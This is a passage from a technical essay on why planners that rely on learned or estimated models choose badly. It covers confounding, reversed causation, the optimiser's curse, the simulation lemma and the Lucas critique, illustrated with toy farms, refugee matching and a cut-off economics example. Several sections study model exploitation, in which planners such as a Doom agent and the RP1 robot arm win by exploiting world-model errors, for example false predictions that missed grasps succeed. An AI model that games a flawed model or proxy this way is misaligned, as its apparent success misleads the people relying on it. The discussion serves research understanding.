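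The same team found the effect in richer simulations. In a three-dimensional maze, food appears at random at the left or right end of a corridor. A trained agent walks towards the food, so in its records turning left goes with food on the left. The ordinary partial model predicted food too often, while a version that also represents part of the agent's decision process correctly predicted it about half of the time. In a version of Pac-Man with randomly moving ghosts, planning with the ordinary partial model earned visibly less than planning with that version. These are all games, and some were built to show the effect, so they don't establish how large it is elsewhere. In general, though, any information that the policy used and the model lacks acts as a confounder. The exception is a fully predictable environment, such as a forest containing only teddies, where the model would lose nothing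 by leaving out the bear.

### When the planner moves its own indicator

A planner's records can omit something in the environment, as in FuzzyBear, or something the planner did, as when the dog presses the button in Ashton's barometer problem.

The payoffs determine how much the dog loses from this omission. Going out without a coat has an expected payoff of 5.12 after an untouched high reading and 0 after a press. After a low reading, the chance of rain is 0.82. Wearing the coat earns 4 in rain and loses 8 in sunshine, so its expected payoff is 0.82 × 4 − 0.18 × 8 = 1.84. The dog loses 1 for each period it spends indoors, whether it waits or presses the button. The first reading is high half of the time, and the pressure in each period is independent of the pressure in the one before.

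```
press the button if low   ½ × 5.12 + ½ × (−1 + 0)          =  2.06
wear the coat if low      ½ × 5.12 + ½ × 1.84              =  3.48
wait until high           V = ½ × 5.12 + ½ × (−1 + V)   →  V  =  4.12
```

In the last line, V is the value of the waiting strategy. It appears on both sides because a dog that waits faces the same problem again. These figures ignore the discount that the learners applied to later rewards. They match the averages Ashton reports from 10,000 test episodes: 2.05 for DQN, which learned to press the button, and 4.15 for A2C, which learned to wait. Pressing earns half as much as waiting, and less than trusting the barometer's reading and dressing accordingly.

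Because of the omission, DQN overvalues pressing when it learns from its store of past experience. Suppose a share f of the high readings in the store followed a press. Going out without a coat on a high reading then appears to be worth 5.12 × (1 − f), and pressing appears to be worth 1 less than that. Pressing looks better than wearing the coat as long as f is below about 0.44, although pressing's true value is −1. Another likely reason that only DQN made this error is that it values an action by the situation the action leads to, and it can't distinguish a forced high reading from a genuine one. A2C gives an action more direct credit for the rewards that follow it.

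In a second experiment, pressure stayed the same from one period to the next 75% of the time, so the weather outside the window became a second clue. DQN still learned to press the button in all ten runs and earned 0.87 on average, compared with 3.58 for A2C. When Ashton let the learners see the pressure directly, neither ever pressed the button.

Neither algorithm plans with a model, but a planner that estimated the chance of sunshine from the same stored data would get the same blurred figure. Ten runs of a toy problem show that the failure can happen, but they provide little evidence of how often it happens in practice.

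The problem goes away in this case if the description of the situation includes whether the dog pressed the button in the last period. A high reading forced by the button and one that occurs without it then become different situations, worth 0 and 5.12 respectively, so pressing no longer looks useful. Ashton says only that adding past actions "may solve the problem", and warns that in real applications an action's effects can last too long for any fixed amount of history to cover.

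Even without a record of the press, the data can suggest that the planner is moving the indicator. From the day the planner begins to act, the indicator becomes more favourable while its link to the outcome weakens. Once the dog starts pressing, for example, it goes out on a high reading every time, but the sun shines on only 66% of its walks, compared with 82% of walks after an untouched high reading. A failing sensor can also weaken the link, so the date matters. Maintenance logs or another instrument can help separate the two explanations.

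A planner's routine can distort its records even if the planner never acts on an indicator. *Policy confounding* is the term for correlations that a policy creates by influencing both earlier and later observations. Suppose a delivery robot always charges its battery before it crosses a yard. In its records, being in the yard goes with having a full battery, so a model can learn to ignore the battery gauge there. If someone carries the robot into the yard with a flat battery, the model's prediction fails. *Bad Habits* (2023) shows in theory and in experiments that agents can pick up such correlations by following the same trajectories, and that the resulting habits fail when the agents leave those trajectories. *Breaking Habits* (2025) notes that this can happen within a single environment whose rules never change. A model that predicts well along the planner's usual routes but badly a short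 way off them is a sign of policy confounding.

Some modern world models learn from records that contain no actions. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models for robots and other systems that act in the physical world. It notes that large video collections are much easier to get than records in which someone tried several actions from the same starting point and labelled the results. A model trained on video alone can learn what usually happens next when whoever was recorded is acting, but generating realistic video doesn't show that it can predict the effects of actions a planner chooses.

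### Reversed arrows and missing paths

A causal model can contain every relevant variable and still have an arrow pointing the wrong way. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a pavement is slippery on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. A modeller can write the joint probabilities of rain and slipperiness in two ways.

```
rain → slippery     P(rain) = 0.30        P(slippery | rain) = 0.90

P(slippery | no rain) = 0.10

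slippery → rain     P(slippery) = 0.34    P(rain | slippery) ≈ 0.79

P(rain | not slippery) ≈ 0.05
```

Both versions give the same probability to every combination of rain and slipperiness, so daily records can't show which is right, however many there are. The predictions differ if someone dries the pavement: the chance of rain stays at 30% in the first version and falls to about 5% in the second. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) makes this point with a larger example that includes the season and a lawn sprinkler. We know from common sense that slippery pavements don't cause rain, but the reversed model is adequate for purely statistical purposes.

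A planner whose model reverses cause and effect tries to produce a cause by producing its effect. Rezende and colleagues mention a model that learns from medical records that leaving hospital makes people more likely to be healthy. The association is real because doctors send patients home once they have recovered, but a planner that used this model to improve public health would discharge every patient, recovered or not.

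The hospital example also shows that reversal and confounding overlap. If the records include each patient's health on the morning of the decision, a modeller can compare how equally healthy patients fared after being sent home or kept in. If the records leave it out, that health is a hidden common cause of the discharge and of later health, as the kind of bear was of the hug and the reward.

Dates can show that a model has cause and effect reversed. If a patient starts recovering before discharge, the discharge can't have caused the recovery, although a weekly summary may hide the order by putting both in the same row. It is less safe to infer that an earlier event caused a later one, because people act on forecasts. If a farmer waters on Monday because a heatwave is forecast for Tuesday, the records will show watering before wilting, even though the heat caused the wilting.

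Other variables sometimes help show which way the arrows run, too. Suppose a sprinkler runs on randomly chosen days, and both the sprinkler and rain make the pavement slippery. Over all days, the sprinkler and the rain are unrelated. Among slippery days they are related, because rain is more likely if the sprinkler was off. If the arrows ran from the pavement to the sprinkler and the rain, with nothing else connecting them, the two would be related over all days but unrelated among slippery days. Data on only two variables can't show either pattern.

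A planner's causal model can also be missing an arrow. The model may correctly include the proxy's effect on the goal but omit another route by which the action used to change the proxy affects the goal. Suppose a planner intends to help crops by raising soil moisture with water from a salty well, but all the moisture in its records came from rain. Each unit of moisture improves the condition of the crops by 2. Each unit of well water adds one unit of moisture and one unit of salt, and each unit of salt worsens the condition of the crops by 3.

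```
well water  →  moisture  →  crops      +2
well water  →  salt      →  crops      −3

----
effect of one unit of well water       −1
```

The model predicts that the crops will improve by 2 per unit, but they get worse by 1. The model is right about the effect of moisture, and its only error is that it leaves out the path through salt. It couldn't have learned that path from data collected in years when nobody used the well.

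*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) gives a hypothetical software example. A coding agent makes a valid change to the structure of a database, as the user asked, but the change also removes a rule that keeps entries in one table consistent with entries in another. Other services depend on that rule, and they fail one or two steps later. A model that checked only whether the change ran and matched the request would have approved it. The agent's records might not show the harm if they cover only the database and the damage appears elsewhere.

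A missing path is harmless if the planner estimates the action's effect on the goal directly, from data in which the action was unrelated to anything else that affects the goal. With a few seasons of randomly timed irrigation from the salty well, a regression of crops on irrigation would give −1, even if nobody had thought of salt. The risk arises when the planner combines separate estimates of the action's effect on the proxy and the proxy's effect on the goal. If the records include some irrigated weeks, regressing crops on both moisture and irrigation can reveal the missing path. If irrigation works only through moisture, its own coefficient should be zero, and here it would be −3. The coefficient can also be nonzero because of a confounder, such as heat that prompts the farmer to irrigate, or zero because the harm builds up slowly and the records are short.

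### When logged data are enough

A planner can still learn the effects of actions from ordinary records, without any causal methods, if the model's inputs include everything that influenced both the recorded actions and the outcome, and if the records cover the actions the planner is considering in the situations where it might take them. Madapathi gives a similar condition, that P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) are the same if the model includes the agent's own action and the full state, and nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome.

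FuzzyBear meets the condition once the records show the kind of bear and include some hugs of each kind. The model then learns that hugging a teddy earns 1 and hugging a grizzly loses 0.5, whatever the agent's habits were, and a planner can work out that the forest is worth at most 0.5. Records from an agent that played perfectly would still not meet the condition because they would contain no hugged grizzlies, so someone would have to guess the result of hugging one or test it.

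*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) states three assumptions under which recorded data can be used to predict the outcome of an intervention. Let H be the recorded history up to the decision, A the action and Y the outcome. Under these assumptions, P(Y | H, do(A)) = P(Y | H, A).

- Consistency: when the recorded action was a, the recorded outcome is the one that setting the action to a would have produced.
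- Conditional exchangeability: among cases with the same recorded history, the action taken is unrelated to what the outcome would have been under each possible action.
- Positivity: in every situation the planner evaluates, the behaviour policy took each action under consideration with a probability above zero.

The second assumption rules out hidden confounders, and the third requires coverage. Consistency fails if one label refers to different things. In the farm's records, "high soil moisture" meant rain, but the planner produced it with salty water from a well.

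Yu shows that coverage and the absence of confounders are separate requirements by constructing pairs of worlds that produce identical records. In the first pair, the person who made the records always took action 0. In the second, that person tossed a coin, took action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails, and left the toss out of the records.

| What the records show | How the world works | Result of setting the action to 1 |
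|---|---|---|
| Action 0 every time, outcome 0 every time | The outcome is always 0 | 0 |
| The same | The outcome equals the action | 1 |
| Actions 0 and 1 equally often, outcome always equal to the action | The outcome equals the action | 1 |
| The same | The outcome equals the coin | 1 half of the time |

The last two rows cover both actions thoroughly but still don't settle the question. The problem is the same as in the rain gauge example, with the coin in place of the rain.

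Too little coverage can cause trouble even when the records contain every cause. Suppose the farmer on the second farm buys a thermometer and then follows the heat exactly, so that watering always equals heat. The true rule is Y = X − 3U, where X is watering and U is heat, but in these records it can't be told apart from Y = −2U, in which watering does nothing. *AnyGoal* (2026), a paper on world models that learn from expert demonstrations, describes this as a model degenerating into a prediction of behaviour. Where the behaviour policy took only a narrow range of actions, the model can fit the records by learning

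```
P(next state | state)  =  Σ  P(next state | state, action) × π(action | state)
```

The right-hand side averages over the actions the behaviour policy would have taken, so the planner's action makes no difference. This fault is easier to detect than confounding, because a builder can hold the situation fixed, change the action and see whether the prediction changes. If it hardly changes where the action should matter, the model has probably learned what usually happens rather than what the action does. Automatic controllers respond to the same measurement in the same way each time, so they can easily produce records that lead to this fault.

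Whether the condition holds depends largely on who or what chose the recorded actions. If a program chose them, its builder can log every input the program used and add a little randomness to its choices, which meets both requirements. Records of human decisions are harder to trust. A person steering a robot by remote control may see an obstacle that the robot's camera misses, and a doctor may act on a patient's complexion without writing it down.

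A builder can check coverage by counting how often each action occurs in each kind of situation, although this gets difficult when situations have many dimensions. There is no similar check for hidden confounders. Kaddour and colleagues warn that causal assumptions often can't be tested with the available data, so a builder has to justify them from knowledge of how people or programs chose the actions. The condition ensures that the data contain the right answer, given enough data, but not that the learned model will be good. In Madapathi's own simulations, where actions were chosen at random, planning with any of the learned models still produced much worse results than planning with the true equations.

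Where the condition fails, a little experimentation can help more than any amount of further logging. In another of Yu's examples, the records contain only action 0, which always earns ½. Action 1 earns 1 in one possible world and 0 in the other, and the records are the same in both. A planner that chooses action 1 with probability p falls short of the best choice by ½(1 − p) on average in the first world and by ½p in the second. Setting p to ½ minimizes the worst-case shortfall, which is then ¼ in either world. Neither a larger model nor more records can reduce it further. Trying action 1 once identifies the world, and the planner can choose correctly from then on.

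## How the search for the best plan enlarges model errors

A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model overrates it, and usually both are true. The model therefore tends to overestimate the value of the winning plan more than that of a plan picked at random. This happens even when the model has no causal mistakes, so a builder needs to separate the effect of searching from the effect of confounding.

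### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a planning program scores three irrigation schedules, each with a true value of zero, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Although no individual score is biased, the program picks the highest, and the highest of three such errors averages 0.85. The farmer should therefore expect the chosen schedule to fall short of its score by that much. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect, known as the optimiser's curse, for any process that ranks alternatives by their estimated value.

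The shortfall grows with the number of options.

| Equally good options | Average error in the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Each extra option is another chance for a large error, and the program keeps only the option with the largest error. The shortfall grows slowly because large errors are rare in a normal distribution. Having a hundred times as many options roughly doubles it, from 1.54 to 3.24. It would grow faster if the errors had heavier tails.

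Differences between the options' true values reduce the optimizer's curse, but less than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, found an error in their simulation. If the three true values are one unit apart, the program picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected shortfall is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported.

The schedule with the highest score can be the right choice even if its score is too high. Suppose the schedules' true values and the errors in their scores each have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 10 schedules then has an average score of 2.18, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 has an average score of 4.58. In both cases, on average, half of the score is true value and half is error. Searching 1,000 schedules instead of 10 therefore raises the average true value of the chosen schedule from 1.09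 to 2.29, and raises the average overestimate by the same amount.

Searching does harm when the model is more wrong about some options than about others. Suppose the farmer's usual schedule is worth 1, and the program's score for this schedule is exact because it has long experience with it. Every untried schedule is worth 0, but the program's scores for them have errors with a standard deviation of 1. With one untried schedule, the program picks the worse schedule 16% of the time. It does so 50% of the time with 4 untried schedules, 82% with 10, and almost always with 100.

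### Where the data are thin

Models usually make their largest errors where they have the fewest records, and a search for high scores tends to end up there. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, demonstrated this with resettlement agencies' problem of choosing the city where each refugee is most likely to find work. Earlier studies had proposed matching refugees to cities with a predictive model and estimated that this would raise employment by 22% to 75%.

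Bastani and colleagues built a simulated version in which matching could not help. A refugee's chance of finding work depended half on personal characteristics and half on the city, and no city suited some people better than others. Each of the 43 cities had a fixed number of places, so reassigning people could change who was likely to find work, but not the expected number of jobs. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to match another 1,000, and then used the same models to estimate the gain from matching. With the kind of model used in one of the earlier studies, the estimated gain was around 60%.

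Confounding can't explain this result because the simulation assigned refugees to cities at random. The matching program sent people to the cities where the model happened to overestimate their chances. Two other kinds of model also produced false gains, though smaller ones. These results don't show that real matching schemes fail. One of the earlier research groups has begun checking its gains without relying on a model's predictions, and Bastani and colleagues describe its preliminary results as promising.

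Choosing a plan with one model and evaluating it with another, trained on separate data, protects against random errors. It doesn't protect against errors that repeat from sample to sample, which thin data can also produce. In an example from the same paper, a refugee's outcome depends only on a personal characteristic x, such as qualifications, and each unit of x adds b to the outcome in either of two cities. Nearly everyone in the data went to city B, so a model in which x matters only in B fits the records as well as one in which x matters in both cities.

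```
truth                b·x in city A         b·x in city B
fitted model         (b/2)·x in city A     b·x in city B
```

The model is fitted by ridge regression, which keeps coefficients small and here splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. Its predictions are accurate for almost everyone in the records, but it wrongly predicts a smaller penalty in city A for people with below-average x, so the planner sends them there. If x follows a standard normal distribution, the model predicts an average gain of about 0.2b per person, but the true gain is zero. A model trained on a fresh sample would split the effect the same way, so it would appear to confirm the gain.

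Researchers often use the same model to choose a decision and to estimate how much it helps. Bastani and colleagues looked at 55 papers in *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported an improvement. In 53 of them the estimated improvement came from a model, and in 35 it came from the same model that had been used to choose the decision.

### How one-step errors accumulate

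A planner that looks several steps ahead feeds each prediction into the next, so small errors at each step can add up to a large error in the predicted total reward. The simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning, gives an upper bound on that error. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives both the original bound and the smallest one that always holds.

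Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ sets how much the planner cares about later rewards, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. The effective horizon h is 1/(1 − γ), which is also the largest total a plan can earn. With γ = 0.9, for example, h is 10. Two quantities describe the model's errors:

- r is the largest error in the predicted reward for one step.
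- δ is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, in any situation and after any action.

For any one policy, the gap between its true value and the value the model predicts is at most

```
original limit     r·h  +  δ·h·(h − 1)

tight limit        h  −  (1 − r)·h / (1 + (h − 1)·δ)
```

An error in the predicted reward affects one step, so these errors add up in proportion to the horizon, h. An error in the predicted next state is worse because every later prediction starts from the wrong state. This can happen at about h steps and can lose about h steps' worth of reward each time, so the original limit grows with the square of the horizon.

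Over long horizons the original limit becomes too large to be useful, because it keeps adding misplaced probability even after the total has reached 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the predicted distribution still overlaps with the true one. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap. With δ = 0.01, at least 90% remains after 10 steps and at least 36% after 100.

An example with a water pump shows that the tight limit can't be improved. The pump earns 1 a day while it works. In reality it never breaks, but in the model it has a 1% chance each day of breaking for good. With an effective horizon of 100 days, the pump's true value is 100 and its value in the model is about 50.

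| Effective horizon | Largest possible total | Original limit (δ = 0.01, r = 0) | Tight limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The lemma limits how far a policy's value in the model can differ from its value in reality. But a planner also uses the model to choose the policy. The model may underestimate the best policy's value by the full limit and overestimate the chosen policy's value by the same amount, so the chosen policy can be worse than the best one by up to twice the limit.

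Since the limit holds for every policy, it also caps the optimiser's curse. However many policies the planner tries, it can't find one that the model overrates by more than the limit. But a builder rarely knows r and δ. Both are worst cases over all situations and actions, while a test on held-out data gives an average over those in the records. The refugee model had a small average error but a large one in the city where almost nobody had gone. r and δ must also account for what happens when the planner sets the action. In the FuzzyBear game, the partial model matched the records perfectly but was still wrong by 0.6 about the reward for hugging.

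### When the model ranks two policies the wrong way round

A limit on the size of an error doesn't settle whether the planner will choose badly. If the model overrates every plan by the same amount, the planner still picks the best one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore define model exploitation by the ranking of policies. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

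```
in reality      value of π   >  value of π′
in the model    value of π′  >  value of π
```

A planner that has to choose between these two will take the worse one.

We can see when such a pair exists by treating a policy as a row of dials, each of which sets the probability of an action in some situation. On a small farm, one dial could be for watering on a dry day and another for fertilising. The policy's value changes as the farmer turns the dials, and the gradient of that value is the combination of turns that raises it fastest. The true value and the model's estimate of it each have a gradient.

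Suppose that turning up the watering dial by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the value, both in reality and in the model. Fertiliser does nothing on this soil, but the model predicts that turning up its dial by 0.1 adds 0.2. Turning watering down by 0.1 and fertiliser up by 0.1 therefore raises the predicted value by 0.1 but lowers the real value by 0.1.

```
change in reality       −0.1 + 0    =  −0.1
change in the model     −0.1 + 0.2  =  +0.1
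```

The old and new settings are a reversed pair. Such a pair exists whenever the two gradients point in different directions, even if not opposite ones, because some way of turning the dials is then uphill in the model and downhill in reality. Reversals are impossible only if the two gradients point the same way at every setting.

The paper's main theorem builds on this. It applies when the model and reality are both non-trivial, meaning that each gives some policies a higher value than others, and non-equivalent, meaning that they don't rank all policies in the same order. Under these conditions, any set of policies that contains an open subset also contains a reversed pair. A set contains an open subset if the planner can make any small enough change to some policy in it without leaving the set.

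The theorem goes beyond its assumption that the two orders differ, because it rules out the case where they disagree only about ties, with the model giving the same value to two policies that differ in reality. The value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in the dial settings, so if the two gradients point the same way throughout even a small region, they do so everywhere, and the two orders are identical. Otherwise the gradients point in different directions somewhere in the region, and a small step there produces a reversal.

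The theorem still applies if the planner considers only good policies or only nearly deterministic ones, because the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best value contains an open subset, as does the set of nearly deterministic policies. It doesn't apply to a planner that chooses from a finite list of policies, because a finite list has no open subset. Only some finite lists are safe, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave open which conditions make them so.

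The theorem proves that a reversed pair of policies exists, but not how large the reversal is or how likely a planner is to encounter it. It covers only problems with finitely many states and actions. The best policy in the model may not belong to a reversed pair. If water and fertiliser are free, the planner on the small farm sets both to the maximum, and the crops do as well as they can. But if the farmer can afford only one, the planner spends everything on fertiliser and the crops get no benefit.

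A related problem, in which the model is right but the reward is wrong, gives some evidence of how often stronger optimisation makes results worse. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with random pairs of true and proxy rewards, then optimised the proxy harder and harder. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and later fell. The fall was less severe for agents that gave little weight to later rewards. This figure is only a rough guide to how often model exploitation occurs. It depends on how Karwowski and colleagues drew their random rewards, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of a faulty reward, but not the other way round.

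### The safe horizon

Tiny reversals do little damage. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore introduce a tolerance, ε, and count a reversal only if the gap between the two policies is larger than ε both in reality and in the model. They then use the tight simulation lemma to find how far ahead a planner can look before such a reversal becomes possible.

If the true value of π is more than ε above that of π′, but the model predicts that π′ is better by more than ε, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error is larger than ε. This can't happen if the lemma's limit on each error is at most ε. The safe horizon H is the effective horizon at which that limit equals ε, assuming no error in the rewards.

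```
H(ε, δ)  =  [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

ε = 1,  δ = 0.01       (2 + √400) / 2      =   11
ε = 1,  δ = 0.0001     (2 + √40,000) / 2   =  101
```

With a tolerance ε of 1, the most a plan can earn in a single step, and a one-step error δ of 0.01, the planner can safely use an effective horizon of 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon to 101 steps, only about nine times as long. A simpler rule from the paper, √(ε/δ), gives horizons of 10 and 100 steps.

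The pump shows why the formula can't give a stronger guarantee. Suppose the pump never breaks at its slow speed, but has a 1% chance each day of breaking for good at its fast speed. The model reverses the two speeds. At an effective horizon of 11, running the pump slowly is actually worth 11 and running it fast is worth 10, while the model gives 10 and 11. The real and modelled values differ by exactly 1 for each speed, and with any longer horizon the difference exceeds the tolerance.

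The number of steps the formula allows depends on how the builder expresses the tolerance. A fixed tolerance of one unit is 9% of the largest possible total at 11 steps but only 1% at 101. If the builder instead accepts reversals of up to 10% of the largest possible total, the same lemma allows about 12 steps with an error of 0.01 and about 1,112 with an error of 0.0001, so the horizon grows almost in proportion to the model's accuracy.

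The safe horizon also doesn't keep the planner's loss below ε. Suppose the fast speed really breaks the pump on 2% of days and the slow speed never does, but the model predicts 1% for both. At 11 steps the model values both speeds at 10, so a rounding error could make the planner choose the fast one. The fast speed is really worth 9.17 and the slow speed 11, so that choice loses 1.83. This doesn't count as a reversal because the model doesn't value either speed clearly above the other. The loss is limited by Lobel and Parr's bound, which here is 2.

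### Exploitation in learned world models

In an early demonstration in 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of the video game Doom, and the agent won in the model but failed in the game. Bhamidipaty and colleagues trace the phrase "model exploitation" to that work and to a 2019 paper by Michael Janner and others, though engineers had already written in the 1990s about controllers exploiting a model's errors.

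World models have improved a great deal since then, but planners still find plans that exploit the models' errors. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a planner called RP1 to make a simulated robot arm pick up a cube and put it down at a goal position. A latent world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers and predicts how the arm's actions change those numbers. RP1 learned by repeatedly revising its plans so that a fixed world model would score them higher.

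With one of the two world models Sommer and Schilling tried, RP1 succeeded in 92.7% of tasks with a goal 25 steps away, although an arm that did nothing would have succeeded in 56%. When they inspected the failures, they found that the world model predicted success for grasps that missed. When the gripper closed beside the cube, the model still predicted that the cube would attach to the arm. A plan with an inaccurate grasp could therefore score as well as one with an accurate grasp. They don't say how many failures were of this kind. Retraining the model on the planner's failures made the false predictions less common but didn't eliminate them.

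Two details of the experiment complicate the explanation that the planner tried too many options. RP1 ran the world model only 9 times per decision, compared with 9,000 for a standard planner that samples candidate plans at random and refines the best. But training had already adapted RP1 to the same world model, so most of its search took place before the test began. Sommer and Schilling had also kept each action close to the range in the demonstrations, so that the planner would stay in situations covered by the model's training data. This wasn't enough, since a series of ordinary movements can still end with the gripper in the wrong place. Missed grasps may have been rare in the training recordings, in which case too little data would explain the error, but examining the failures can't confirm that.

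### Thin data and confounding

The definition of exploitation as a reversed ranking applies whether the model's error comes from confounding, too few records, or something else. Confounding and too few records are different problems for someone building a planner, because more search and more data affect them differently, though people often discuss them together.

On the second farm, watering helps the crops, but the fitted line has a slope of −1.73 because the farmer watered more in hot weeks. Suppose the planner compares only two options, half a unit more water than average and half a unit less. Both are well within the farmer's usual range, so the records contain many similar weeks. The planner predicts a loss of 0.86 from more water and a gain of 0.86 from less, so it cuts the water, and the crops get worse by 0.5. If the planner compares 998 more options between those two, it makes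 the same choice with the same error, so narrowing the search doesn't help here.

Errors caused by sparse data are much more likely to lead to a bad choice when the program compares many options. When it had plenty of records of the farmer's usual schedule and only one untried schedule to compare with it, it chose correctly 84% of the time. With a hundred untried schedules, it was almost certain to choose wrongly. More records would also have helped, since they shrink the errors that the search selects.

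The two failures combine in at least three ways. First, a wide search can extend a confounded slope far outside the data. If the planner on the second farm is allowed to cut the water by 3 units instead of 0.5, it does, because the line keeps rising as the water decreases. It predicts a gain of 5.2 and gets a loss of 3. The planner is also extrapolating, since few weeks in the records had so little water, but it cuts the water rather than adding more because of the confounding.

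A planner can also choose among many actions, each with its own confounder. A hospital's records might cover hundreds of treatments, each of which doctors gave to somewhat healthier or sicker patients for reasons they didn't record. The planner then favours the treatments whose patients were healthiest to begin with. Suppose all the treatments work equally well, and hidden differences between patients bias the estimates with a standard deviation of 1. For comparison, suppose only sampling noise affects the estimates, with a standard deviation of 1 when each treatment has one record.

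| Treatments compared | Records of each | Winner overrated by, with sampling noise only | Winner overrated by, with confounding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.15 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.32 | 3.24 |

With confounding, the optimiser's curse grows with the number of options as before, but a hundred times as much data leaves it unchanged.

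Finally, a confounded error can accumulate over the horizon. In FuzzyBear, a misled planner that visits the forest and hugs whatever it meets earns 0.35 less than it would at home. If it faces the same choice at every step and never updates its model, the total loss is 3.5 at an effective horizon of 10 and 35 at 100. Shortening the horizon would reduce the total without improving any single choice.

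The same limitation affects penalties for uncertainty, which lower a plan's score when the model's training data contains little like it. Such a penalty could have kept the refugee planner from relying on the city with hardly any records. On the second farm, the training data includes thousands of weeks with slightly less water than average, so the penalty would be close to zero and the planner would still reduce the water.

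## Worked cases from economic policy

Unlike the farmer's crops, which don't respond to an irrigation plan before it reaches them, firms, workers and savers make forecasts and change their behaviour when they notice that a central bank has changed its policy. An estimated equation that fitted decades of records can therefore stop holding soon after the bank starts using it to set interest rates. In the earlier table of five errors, this is the response to the policy itself.

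### The Phillips curve with numbers

The Phillips curve is the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. The economist A. W. Phillips published it in 1958, using British wages and unemployment from 1861 to 1957, and by the 1960s many economists treated it as a menu from which a government could choose. Suppose the true relation, with everything in per cent, is

```
unemployment  =  5 − (inflation − expected inflation)

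loss          =  unemployment² + inflation²
```

Workers and firms agree on wages based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, firms hire more people because labour is cheap relative to what they can charge. If everyone has foreseen the inflation, unemployment is 5% however high inflation is.

The planner's records come from years in which people expected no inflation and actual inflation varied slightly around zero by chance. The planner finds that unemployment = 5 − inflation fits these records perfectly. It then minimises the loss, (5 − inflation)² + inflation², by choosing inflation of 2.5. It expects unemployment of 2.5 and a loss of 12.5, compared with 25 if it did nothing.

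In the first year, the plan works as predicted. Suppose people then expect each year's inflation to equal the previous year's, and the planner responds to each shift in the curve's height by picking the best point on the new curve.

| Year | Expected inflation | Inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 38.3 |
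| 4 | 4.38 | 4.69 | 4.69 | 43.9 |
| Eventually | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

By the end of the third year the losses add up to 78.9, compared with 75 for three years of zero inflation. In the long run unemployment returns to 5, and the planner's yearly loss is twice the 25 it would have had with zero inflation. A planner that never updated its curve and held inflation at 2.5 would end up with a yearly loss of 31.25, which is also worse than with zero inflation.

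Ending up at 5 and 5 doesn't prove that the planner's model was wrong. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government can understand expectations perfectly and still end up with needlessly high inflation. Each year it takes that year's expected inflation as given, and a little extra inflation then looks worthwhile. That government needs a way to commit itself to low inflation. It already knows that lower inflation wouldn't raise unemployment once people expected it, whereas the planner with the wrong model believes that unemployment would rise permanently.

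### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made a general argument out of this problem. The forecasting models of the time described an economy with an equation of the form

```
next state  =  F(current state, policy, θ, shock)
```

F is the form of the equations for saving, investment, wages and so on, and θ stands for the numbers that economists estimated from past data. To compare two policies, they ran two paths of taxes or interest rates through the same F and θ. The comparison is valid only if F and θ are invariant to policy, that is, if they stay the same whichever policy the government chooses.

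Lucas argued that F and θ generally don't stay fixed when policy changes, because they summarise people's decisions, most of which depend on what people expect. An economist who changes the policy and holds θ fixed is assuming that people's forecasts stay the same even though what they are forecasting has changed. Lucas concluded that a change in policy will systematically alter the equations economists estimated under the old policy, which became known as the Lucas critique.

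Lucas argued that a model can have exactly the right θ for the old policy and still be wrong about a new one, because the true relation can change when the policy does. He praised the models' short-term forecasts and expected them to improve, but he denied that good forecasts were evidence that a model could compare policies.

In place of a path, Lucas proposed treating a policy as a rule with its own parameters, λ, and letting people's behaviour depend on them:

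```
policy      =  G(current state, λ, shock)
next state  =  F(current state, policy, θ(λ), shock)
```

A change in λ now changes what the government does, and it also changes θ because people adapt to the new rule. In the Phillips curve example, λ is the average inflation rate the planner aims for, and the height of the curve depends on λ.

Lucas's example of an investment tax credit shows how large the second effect can be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much more equipment firms buy when the government refunds part of the price, and their method treated every change in the credit as permanent. Governments mostly used the credit to fight recessions, however, so firms had reason to think it would soon end. Suppose a machine costs 1, the interest rate is 14% and the machine loses 15% of its substance in a year. Using it for a year costs the purchase price plus interest,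 minus what it is worth at the end. With a 10% credit, and leaving out the tax on profits, the costs are

```
no credit, now or later              1.00 × 1.14  −  0.85 × 1.00  =  0.290
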